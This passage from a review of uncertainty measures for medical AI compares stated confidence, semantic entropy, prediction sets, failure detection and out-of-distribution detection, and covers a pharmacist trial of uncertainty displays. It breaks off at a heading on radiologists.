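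Lowering a language model's temperature makes its answers more consistent but adds no medical knowledge. If the most likely answer were dangerous, the model would repeat it at a low temperature. A consistency figure therefore means little without the temperature at which it was measured.

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee family doctors in Germany. Some of them informally checked a language model's consistency by questioning it about its answers, and disregarded answers with contradictions they could not resolve. But a follow-up question in the same conversation does not produce an independent answer, because the model bases its next answer partly on its previous one.

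### Stated confidence

The simplest measure is to ask the model how sure it is, which might produce a reply such as "very likely" or "90%". This takes one extra question and needs no access to the model's internal calculations. However, the reply is also generated text, so answers rated "90%" may not be correct 90% of the time.

*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that reads images, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The AUC here shows how well the measure separates wrong answers from right ones, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

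| Question set | Correct answers | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.146 | 0.63 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445 | 0.53 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.656 | 0.49 |

If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Its average confidence would then have been about 85% on the easiest set, where it was right 70% of the time, and 89% on the hardest, where it was right 24% of the time. A doctor would have seen nearly the same average confidence on both sets.

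Training can correct part of this. Senoglu and colleagues had the model answer each training question ten times, then trained it to state a confidence close to the share of its answers that were correct. In some of the training, they replaced the real images with black ones so that the model would learn to be less confident when it lacked evidence. On new questions from OmniMedVQA, the collection used for training, the AUC rose to 0.93. On the hardest set, the calibration error fell to 0.18 because the model became less confident about hard questions in general, but the AUC was still only 0.51, meaning that its confidence barely separated correct answers from wrong ones.

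### From agreement to semantic entropy

Answer consistency is the degree to which a language model gives answers with the same meaning when a question is repeated or reworded. A simple measure is the share of answers that make the most common recommendation, which is 0.7 in the warfarin example. Software must first group the answers by meaning, since "start nitrofurantoin" and "I would choose nitrofurantoin" are different wordings of the same advice. A common method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.

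Semantic entropy takes account of every group, not just the largest. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trace the method to Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*.

For ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, this gives

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

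The entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, so it requires access to those probabilities.

Some researchers convert the entropy into a confidence score. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions with four options, divides the entropy by its maximum, ln 4, and subtracts the result from 1. The table shows the score for several ways ten answers could split.

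| Split of ten answers | Share in the largest group | Semantic entropy | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Ten answers split evenly between two options get a higher confidence score than ten split 7, 2 and 1 among three, because there are fewer competing options. But if only one option is correct, at most half the evenly split answers can be right. The score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and its calibration error depends partly on the formula used to calculate it. A doctor would probably find "seven of ten answers recommended nitrofurantoin" easier to interpret.

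Entropy estimates from only ten answers also tend to be too low, because small samples miss rare meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) checks such estimates against ones from 100 answers. If a model recommends a dangerous drug 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) that none of ten answers will recommend it. Even ten identical answers are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that answers differently up to 26% of the time.

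### Medical tests of the measures

Testoni and Calixto compared the measures on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties, using ten open models. They obtained stated confidence by showing each model the question and its own answer and asking for a certainty score. For semantic entropy, they collected ten answers to each question, shuffling the options each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen.

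Semantic entropy performed best overall, both in separating right from wrong answers and in calibration. It worked well for nearly all the models, even the smallest, whereas stated confidence was generally more reliable in larger ones. The main drawback of semantic entropy is that it requires ten answers instead of one.

The more accurate model did not always have the better uncertainty estimates. DeepSeek-R1-70B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got about 89% of the paediatrics questions right. Llama-3.1-70B got about 85% right but was better calibrated. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model tested, had the highest AUC but was among the worst calibrated and answered only 48% of the cardiology questions correctly. A hospital would be unwise to choose it just because its errors are easier to detect, since DeepSeek-R1-70B got 83% of the same questions right and so left far fewer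 errors to find.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports results on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. In one comparison, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.84, while entropy that treated each wording as a separate answer had an AUC of 0.68. On general trivia questions the gap was much smaller, at 0.79 against 0.76. Another method asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true". This method reached 0.79 on BioASQ, so a model's assessment of its own answer can be informative when measured this way.

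Semantic entropy did much worse in *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.62 and calibration errors of 0.21 to 0.48 on medical questions. The paper is about ambiguous questions, and its own detector had near-perfect AUCs in the same comparison, so the test probably measured detection of ambiguous questions more than detection of wrong answers. Semantic entropy can easily miss ambiguity. If the doctor did not mention whether the woman was allergic to any antibiotics, the model could assume in all ten answers that she was not.

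Most of these tests used open models that are older and weaker than the ones doctors use in 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but we cannot infer from this whether their remaining mistakes vary more or less from one attempt to the next. In Testoni and Calixto's study, the reasoning models were often among the most accurate but did not consistently have better uncertainty estimates than general-purpose models.

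### Rewording the question

Repeating a question shows how much the answer varies through random sampling, while rewording it or adding irrelevant details shows how much the answer depends on those changes. A model might recommend nitrofurantoin ten times out of ten, then switch to ciprofloxacin when the doctor adds that the woman has hay fever. A temperature near zero would hide the variation from sampling but would not prevent this switch. Both methods use the same model throughout, whereas the bootstrap rebuilds it.

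NOHARM, the benchmark of potential harm, tests models on reworded versions of its 100 cases. A language model proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists chose ten that would alter how the case looked but not the right recommendations. This produced 1,000 variants. Wu and colleagues found that every model performed worse on these variants, though the clinical AI tools declined less than the general models.

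Wu and colleagues' text does not give the size of the decline. Their graph plots worst-case performance against the number of variants, and a worst score can only fall or stay the same as the number of attempts grows. Some decline would therefore appear even if the wording of the case never changed. If a model's scores on repeated attempts at one case had a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, the lowest of 11 scores would be about 8 points below the model's average. Running the original case 11 times would show how much of the decline comes from the changes to the case.

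A model's answers can depend as much on the instructions as on the case. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved but the clinical tools got worse. A hospital that tests a tool with one prompt and installs it with another may therefore get different results.

A detail about the patient can also change the answer when it shouldn't. *Calibrated?* reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts accuracy and confidence. Repeating the question would not necessarily reveal this, because the model could give the same worse answer every time for one group of patients. Developers would have to ask the question with and without the detail to find the distortion.

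### Consistent answers can be wrong

Ten answers from one model are not independent, because they all come from the same training. Suppose the doctor had written that the woman also has severe kidney disease. Nitrofurantoin would then work poorly and could be toxic. A model that always failed to account for this would still recommend the drug all ten times, with a semantic entropy of zero.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was wrong on general questions when all its answers to a question had the same meaning. About 25% of these unanimous answers were wrong on the TriviaQA question set, and 44% on CSQA. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so it detects the errors no better than chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.5. A measure based on the model's raw scores reached AUCs of 0.62 and 0.67, so those scores still carried a weak sign of uncertainty. A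 stronger model would probably be wrong less often, but semantic entropy would still miss its unanimous errors.

A good overall AUC can hide many such errors. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half. If a share *u* of the wrong answers is unanimous, the AUC therefore cannot exceed

(1 − *u*) × 1 + *u* × 0.5 = 1 − *u*/2.

With an AUC of 0.84, as on BioASQ, *u* could be as high as 0.32, so up to about a third of the wrong answers could be confident errors. A doctor who checked only the answers that varied would miss all of these errors.

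Language models that grade other models' answers can also be consistent without being correct. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites work by Nasser in which each model graded consistently but different models hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.042 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If models consistently give different grades to the same answer, at most one of those grades can be correct.

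Variation is better evidence of error than consistency is of correctness, because two contradictory answers cannot both be right. But answers can differ without contradicting each other. For example, two antibiotics may both be acceptable, and NOHARM's physicians could mark such options as equivalent. Software that did not recognise equivalent answers would produce false alarms.

### When every answer omits the same thing

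Most tests of these measures in medicine use multiple-choice questions, in which the model cannot leave out a recommendation. Yet omissions make up most of the severe errors on NOHARM.

Semantic entropy works poorly on long management plans if the software compares whole plans. Suppose a plan should contain ten items, and the model includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that two plans both include or both omit a given item is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The chance that they contain the same items is 0.82<sup>10</sup>, or 14%. The plans would be similar, but the entropy would be high for nearly every patient.

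Counting each recommendation separately is more useful. In the warfarin example, suppose four of the ten answers include repeating the patient's blood-clotting test within a few days. Software that compared all ten could add the test to the plan or flag that only four included it.

Comparing the ten answers does not reveal a missing recommendation if none of them mentions the test, because they all agree. A model that recommends the test 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of omitting it from all ten answers. More samples would help detect that omission, but not one the model always makes.

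### Disagreement between models

A second model may include information that the first always leaves out. How much this helps depends on how many errors the two models share. Suppose each model answers 10 of 100 questions wrongly, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

| | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models disagree | 18 | 10 |
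| Questions on which they agree | 82 | 90 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1 (1.2%) | 5 (5.6%) |

Agreement between the models is strong evidence that the answer is right if their errors are independent, but much weaker evidence if they share errors. Shared errors are likely because language models learn from much of the same text. For example, a mistake in a widely cited guideline could cause all of them to give the same wrong answer.

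Wu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a different model helps. They had one model revise a plan that either it or another model had written. The revised plans scored 2.6 percentage points higher, on average, when another model had written the original. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more, and some combinations made the plans worse. The experiment measured the quality of the revised plans, so it does not show how reliably disagreement identifies a wrong answer.

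Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the patient. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five models score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 for each of seven types of harm. Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for false or incomplete information were 0.4 times the average. Some of the disagreement therefore came from differences in how harshly the models scored.

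Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use the median of the five scores so that one unusually high score cannot decide the result, and they flag an answer if the median for any type of harm is at least 0.4. However, the system can then miss a danger that two models correctly detected. If the scores for a dangerous dose are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the system does not flag the answer. For rare but serious errors, showing a doctor the two high scores and the models' explanations for them would be safer, although it would cause more false alarms.

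## Whether high uncertainty marks the serious errors

Rebuilt models, confidence scores, prediction sets and repeated answers can each give a doctor a reason to doubt a prediction. They protect patients from serious errors only if they raise doubt about the predictions that are seriously wrong, which is the second premise of the safety argument. Most research tests the weaker claim that uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Computer scientists use the term "failure detection" for identifying wrong predictions this way.

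### Ranking wrong predictions above right ones

The usual score for failure detection is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one.

A risk-coverage curve shows what a hospital would gain by acting on the ranking. It plots the error rate among the predictions the hospital keeps against coverage, with the most confident predictions kept first. "Coverage" here means the share of predictions kept, not how often a prediction set contains the truth. A smaller area under the curve is better.

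Suppose two models each make two errors in ten cases. When each model's predictions are ranked from most to least confident, model A's errors come ninth and tenth, and model B's come second and seventh.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-detection AUC | 1 | 0.38 |
| Error rate, 5 most confident cases | 0% | 20% |
| Error rate, 8 most confident cases | 0% | 25% |
| Error rate, all 10 cases | 20% | 20% |
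| Area under the risk-coverage curve (average of the ten error rates) | 0.03 | 0.24 |

A hospital that had a doctor check model A's two least confident cases would find both errors. With model B, it would find neither.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found a contrast like this between two classifiers of similar accuracy, a single network and the average of two networks, on 917 images of cervical cells. When predictions were ranked from most to least confident, the single network's first error came after 18.3% of them and the pair's after 72.8%. The pair's average area was about half as large (0.0022 against 0.0045), even though its confidence scores were less well calibrated.

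A single confident mistake can greatly change the point at which the first error appears. The area is steadier, and the pair did better on it in all five rounds of testing.

### Ten serious errors in 10,000 cases

The cervical classifiers made about three errors per 100 images. Serious errors may be much rarer. If so, even an uncertainty measure that ranks them well can produce mostly false alarms.

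Suppose a system makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 cases, and an uncertainty measure flags 1,000 of the cases, including 8 of the errors. Clinicians must review 125 flagged cases for each serious error among them. The 9,000 unflagged cases contain the other 2 errors, a rate of 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 1,000 across all cases.

The table varies these figures. The fractions in the last row are long-run averages.

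| Serious errors in 10,000 cases | Cases flagged | Serious errors flagged | Reviews per flagged error | Rate among unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 8 | 125 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 250 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 (flags at random) | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 25 | 1 in 1,650 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 | 1 in 450 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1,250 | 1 in 45,000 |

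The measures in the first row and the last two are equally sensitive, but the number of reviews per error differs a hundredfold. Testing a measure on a dataset where errors are common will therefore make it look far more efficient than it would be in routine care.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. A doctor who reviews 20 flagged cases a day would encounter a serious error about every six working days at 125 reviews per error, but only about every three months at 1,250. If fatigue makes doctors overlook half of the flagged errors, they review twice as many cases for each error they catch.

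Reviews can also do harm. In the first row, 992 of the 1,000 flagged cases contain no serious error. If second-guessing introduced a serious error into 1% of those, the reviews would cause about ten serious errors and prevent at most eight.

Unflagged cases carry the opposite risk, false reassurance. The hypothetical clinicians from the safety argument catch half of all serious errors without an uncertainty display. With one, they catch 80% of flagged errors but only 25% of unflagged ones. If the measure flags 8 of the 10 errors, they catch 69% overall. If it flags fewer than about 45%, they catch fewer errors than they would without the display.

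Results from breast screening show that a low AI score can be reassuring, although these scores measure suspicion of cancer, not uncertainty. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest scores contained 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. If screening found about six cancers per 1,000 examinations, this low-scoring group would contain about 110 cancers in 712,000 examinations, or about 1 in 6,500.

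This rate counts only cancers that the radiologists found, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The 10% of examinations with the highest scores included 93% of those cancers but only 38% of interval cancers. The AI's warning was therefore weakest for the cancers where it would have been most useful. The review in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* showed that some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier images.

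A high score can also direct attention to the wrong place. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI had given a low score in 8 of the 18 cancers that followed a negative screen, an intermediate score in 9 and an elevated score in 1. It had marked the site of the later cancer in only 3 of the 10 cases that scored above the low range.

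### How many errors the measures find

Uncertainty measures find errors, though usually less well than assumed in the first row of the table. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, trained a network to detect eight findings on chest X-rays. Its confidence alone separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUC of 0.74. Adding the spread of 30 predictions made with random dropout raised the AUC to 0.77, a small but statistically clear gain.

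If the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines what share of errors is caught by flagging a given share of cases. At an AUC of 0.77, flagging 10% of cases would catch about 41% of errors. Catching 80% while still flagging only 10% would take an AUC of about 0.93. If serious errors rank like other errors, the X-ray measure falls just short of the 45% that the clinicians in the hypothetical example need.

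Hauke and colleagues caught more errors by flagging far more cases. They passed the results to an AI agent that either accepted each finding or escalated it, for example to a radiologist. The agent escalated 79% of the network's errors when given a yes-or-no warning, compared with 63% when it had to interpret the raw numbers. But it also escalated 84% of the findings with above-median uncertainty, and these escalations alone covered about 42% of all findings.

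Prediction sets seem to do better. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), Hu, Tripodi and colleagues used prediction sets with a 90% coverage target to classify breast and lung cancer samples. When a classifier's first choice was wrong, the set contained the true label 79.7% of the time.

| Task | Possible labels | Average set size | First choice correct | True label kept when first choice was wrong | Sets with one label |
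|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: a form of genetic damage (loss of heterozygosity) | 3 | 1.99 | 59.6% | 75.7% | 23.6% |
| Breast: cancer subtype | 4 | 2.00 | 64.1% | 72.6% | 31.0% |
| Lung: biopsy site | 3 | 2.55 | 45.6% | 87.3% | 1.4% |
| Lung: tumour site | 3 | 2.51 | 44.4% | 84.8% | 3.3% |

The sets list most of the possible labels, which makes the result less impressive. For the lung biopsy site, the average set includes more than two-thirds of the labels. Almost every set has more than one label, so a doctor who treated those sets as warnings would have to review nearly every patient.

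The 79.7% also follows from coverage and accuracy. If every set includes the classifier's first choice, the share of errors in which the set keeps the true label is

(coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

For breast cancer subtypes, this is (0.9017 − 0.641) / (1 − 0.641) = 0.726, the reported figure. The formula also reproduces the other three. With 90% coverage and 90% accuracy, the formula would give zero, so the percentage depends partly on how often these classifiers were wrong.

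Prediction sets can still help individual patients. Hu and colleagues describe a breast cancer that a classifier labelled HER2-low, with a score of 0.368. The true subtype, HER2-negative, scored 0.364. The wrong label would have suggested that the patient was eligible for the drug trastuzumab deruxtecan. The prediction set contained three of the four subtypes, which was a clear reason for further testing. However, the two nearly equal scores alone would have raised the same doubt.

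Repeating questions to a language model gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a test of 1,664 questions about patient records, in which 48 answers had clinically significant errors. The researchers also asked each question in different words and examined 38 pairs in which one answer seemed right and the other wrong. Sixteen of these pairs contained a clinically significant error, so such contradictions were worth checking. But even if all 16 errors were among the original 48, rewording would have produced a contradicting correct answer for only a third of the 48.

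### Counting severe errors separately

Failure-detection scores usually count every error equally, so a measure can score well overall even if it fails to detect serious errors. Suppose a model makes 95 minor errors and 5 serious ones. If the uncertainty measure separates the minor errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.90, but separates the serious ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50), the overall AUC is still 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88.

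In the chest X-ray study, a counted error could be very minor. Hauke and colleagues classed even the faintest, uncertain grade of a finding as positive, so missing a doubtful trace of fluid around the lung counted as much as missing a large amount.

Similar error rates can also have very different consequences. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports that an AI system made errors on 57 of 469 tasks based on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, while experts disagreed with each other on 64. Of the AI's errors, 33 were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' disagreements.

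In the cervical study, the pair of networks made fewer errors than the single network (25 against 31) but missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10). If missing an abnormal cell is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the single network would do less harm when used alone. Albzour and Lam rightly warn that the area under the curve does not reflect how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and that a version weighted by clinical harm is still needed.

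However, their own curve partly eases this worry, because it shows that the pair made no errors in its most confident 72.8% of predictions. All 14 missed cells were therefore among the other 250 or so images, and a cytologist who reviewed those images could have caught every one. But that cut-off comes from the test results, and a new set of images might need a different one. About three-quarters of the cells were also abnormal, whereas most screening samples are normal.

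Few studies test uncertainty measures against the severity of errors, and those that do define severity only roughly. In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) used keyword-like rules to identify high-severity questions in medical exams. They trained small language models on one exam collection and tested them on another. The models gave wrong answers with at least 80% confidence on about 21% of the high-severity questions. Averaging predictions made with random dropout and recalibrating them cut this share to nearly zero.

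The improvement had a major drawback, because the models now rarely gave any answer high confidence. On the new exam, the share of one model's answers above a confidence of 0.7 fell from 54% to 2.6%, and only 54% of those still above it were correct. The area under the risk-coverage curve did not improve. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their method lowers the confidence scale without ranking errors any better. It removes confident errors from what a doctor sees, but leaves almost no confident answers to use.

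*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) offers some evidence that ordinary scores, which count all errors equally, can still identify the better uncertainty methods. It sorts questions about medical images into three levels of potential harm, which a language model drafted and the authors reviewed. Counting errors three times as heavily at the middle level and nine times as heavily at the highest barely changed the ranking of the methods. But it roughly halved the share of answers that a hospital could use with an error rate of at most 20% on one dataset, and slightly raised that share on another.

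Developers can also choose how heavily each error counts. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses squared error for predictions of how long patients will stay in intensive care, so a prediction that is ten days off counts 100 times as much as one that is one day off. This suits bed planning, but a long delay in discharge is not the same as harm to the patient.

NOHARM includes physicians' severity ratings, which most uncertainty studies lack. Researchers could calculate the semantic entropy of each recommendation and check whether it is higher for the severe errors Wu and colleagues identified. This would test the second premise directly for harmful recommendations, but it would not detect anything the model leaves out of every answer.

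### Confident errors

Confident errors become more common when new patients or images differ from the training data. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call these errors silent failures in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. They tested confidence measures on altered images, on images from other sites or equipment, and on types of disease held back from training. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for plain softmax confidence, multiplied by 100. This is roughly the percentage of wrong predictions among those the hospital keeps, averaged over every share of predictions it might keep.

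| Images | Similar to training data | Corrupted (blur, noise, brightness) | Other site or equipment | Types absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | Not tested | 12.1 |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | Not tested |

The skin classifier's excellent results did not extend to the lesion types that Bungert and colleagues had left out of its training. These were benign keratosis-like growths and actinic keratoses, the latter classed as malignant. On these lesions, about half the predictions were wrong on average, so keeping only the confident ones offered little protection. The eight other confidence measures did about as badly, with values of 45.5 to 51.1.

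No alternative was reliably better than softmax confidence across all the tests, although random dropout helped on several. Earlier comparisons reached similar conclusions. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine measures on six medical datasets, and no advanced method consistently beat softmax. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared methods across many sources of error in image classification, and softmax did best overall.

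A measure that works at one hospital can fail at another. One method in Bungert and colleagues' study performed best on skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on images from a Barcelona hospital. A hospital therefore needs to test a measure on its own patients.

These measures can also fail simply because the questions are hard. Senoglu and colleagues found that, on the hardest set of medical image questions, none of the five methods they compared separated right from wrong answers better than chance. The measures would therefore help a doctor least on the questions where errors are most common.

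If a hospital's records mislabel most examples of a rare melanoma as benign, a network trained on them may classify that melanoma as benign with high confidence, and other networks trained on the same labels will probably make the same error.

Wrong labels in the test data create the opposite problem by making confident, correct predictions count as errors. Bungert and colleagues describe a skin image that the network confidently classified as benign although it was labeled malignant. They suggest that either the lesion type had too few training examples or the label was wrong. In the Finnish study, an oncologist reviewed 78 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and found 15 correct. Researchers should check the labels of the most confident errors before attributing those errors to the model.

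### Checking whether the input is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection is a separate check on whether an image or patient record differs from the training data. A classifier's confidence reflects how well a diagnosis fits compared with the others it knows. If the right diagnosis is not among them, the classifier may still be highly confident in a wrong one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why a network can be confident about something unlike anything it was trained on. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two, and an aeroplane may happen to share some of them. Li and colleagues argue that larger networks and ensembles do not solve this problem. A skin classifier could likewise be confident about a rare tumour it has never seen, because it never had to learn what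 makes that tumour different.

Some detectors use the network's internal features instead of its final confidence. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an image's features lie from the average for each diagnosis, relative to their normal spread. With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average, so if training images of moles average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image that scores 18 has a distance of 4. The detector flags images that are far from the average for every diagnosis.

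*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. The hardest images to detect came from related but unfamiliar settings, such as a different cancer or a different set of surgical instruments. Softmax confidence separated these from familiar images with an average AUC of 53 out of 100, barely better than chance, and random dropout did no better. A Mahalanobis method that combined features from many layers of the network reached 96, and the next best method reached 81.

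The figure of 96 probably overstates how well the best method would detect an unfamiliar disease. Its developers tune it with examples of unfamiliar images, and a hospital may not have examples of the next unfamiliar disease. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that the method relied heavily on differences between scanners and laboratories. It separated images almost perfectly when the tumour type, species, scanner and institution all changed, but did much worse when only the tumour type changed, which is the situation a hospital faces when it images a rare disease on its usual scanner.

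Two examples from the benchmark show that confidence can mislead. A network that identified surgical instruments had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled familiar images as a grasper, a tool for holding tissue, but 94% when it gave the same label to images of robotic instruments from another dataset. A second network, trained to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing, gave scans with stroke lesions nearly the same "normal" scores as familiar scans.

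Newer models that combine images with text have a related problem. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that advanced detectors tend to fail when the disease is familiar but the image quality or imaging device has changed.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and raise some false alarms. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), which tests software that outlines organs and tumours, found that the software handled some unfamiliar scans without trouble and failed on some familiar ones. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) also treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors as separate tasks, and disputes the assumption that a strange artefact in an image will make the network uncertain.

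The distinction matters when a hospital buys a new scanner, because a sensitive detector might flag every image from it, even if the classifier still works well, and staff would soon ignore the warnings. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) therefore recommends that detectors flag images from changed equipment only when the classifier gets them wrong, but still flag diseases outside the classifier's categories. But a detector cannot identify in advance which images the classifier will get wrong. For a new scanner, one alert to the team that maintains the software, followed by a test on labelled local images, would be more useful than warning the doctor about every patient.

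## What clinicians do when they are shown uncertainty

An uncertainty measure that flags the right cases still prevents harm only if clinicians take more care on those cases without doing worse on the rest, and if the extra care catches the error. These are the third and fourth premises of the safety argument. A good test compares clinicians who see only the AI's output with clinicians who also see its uncertainty. It also measures their performance separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong, because a gain on one and a loss on the other can cancel out in an overall score. Few experiments on clinicians do both.

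### Pharmacists checking pills

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. Each pharmacist checked 100 filled vials with AI and 100 without, comparing photographs of the pills with a reference photograph of the prescribed drug and then accepting or rejecting each vial. Half of the pharmacists saw a plain display showing whether the pills matched the prescription in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of the AI's predicted probabilities, produced by running the network 50 times with random dropout.

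The AI misidentified the pills in 21 of the 100 vials but gave wrong advice on only 18. In the other three, it mistook one wrong drug for another and still correctly advised rejection. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision.

| AI's advice | Vials | No AI | Plain AI | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
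| Wrongly reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrongly accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The figures without AI come from a different set of images. They are averages for all correctly filled vials (94.6%) and all misfilled ones (81.2%).

Lester concludes that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from bad advice to approve a misfilled drug. The evidence is in the fourth row, where pharmacists rejected the drug in 83.3% of judgements with uncertainty shown and 76.7% without it. But each pharmacist saw only two such vials, so these percentages represent 25 and 23 out of 30 judgements. A rough 95% interval for the effect of showing uncertainty runs from 14 percentage points worse to 27 points better. The trial would have needed about 560 such judgements in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

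There is better evidence that the histogram helped when the AI was right. Among misfilled vials that the AI correctly rejected, pharmacists with the histogram let through about 13 of 330, compared with 27 of 330 for those with the plain display. This difference accounts for 14 of the 16 fewer misfilled vials they let through overall, so most of the safety gain did not come from catching AI errors.

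Pharmacists with the histogram also rejected more correctly filled vials, about 86 of 1,140 compared with 52 for the other group, which is why their overall accuracy was lower. Lester argues that an unnecessary double-check is better than giving a patient the wrong drug. That is reasonable at the trial's rate of about two extra rejections for each misfilled vial caught.

The trade-off would be much less favourable in an ordinary pharmacy. Almost a quarter of the vials in the trial were misfilled, whereas Lester cites a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. Suppose a pharmacy misfilled 1.5% of its vials, the AI were nearly always right, and pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial. Among 10,000 vials, the histogram would lead them to reject about 500 more correct ones and catch about six more misfilled ones, or roughly 80 extra rejections per extra misfill caught. The average American community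 pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so its staff would have about 60 more vials to recheck each week.

Lester suggests that the histogram made pharmacists more likely to reject a vial whatever the AI advised. The results fit this for three of the four kinds of advice. But when the AI wrongly rejected a correct vial, pharmacists with the histogram overruled it more often (86.2% against 81.2%). This is consistent with appropriate reliance, although a difference of about 12 judgements in 240 could easily be chance.

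The pharmacists did not take more time over doubtful vials. Those shown the histogram were faster for all four kinds of advice, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds on average. They were about seven years younger than the other group, which may explain part of the difference in speed.

### Radiologists shown probabilities

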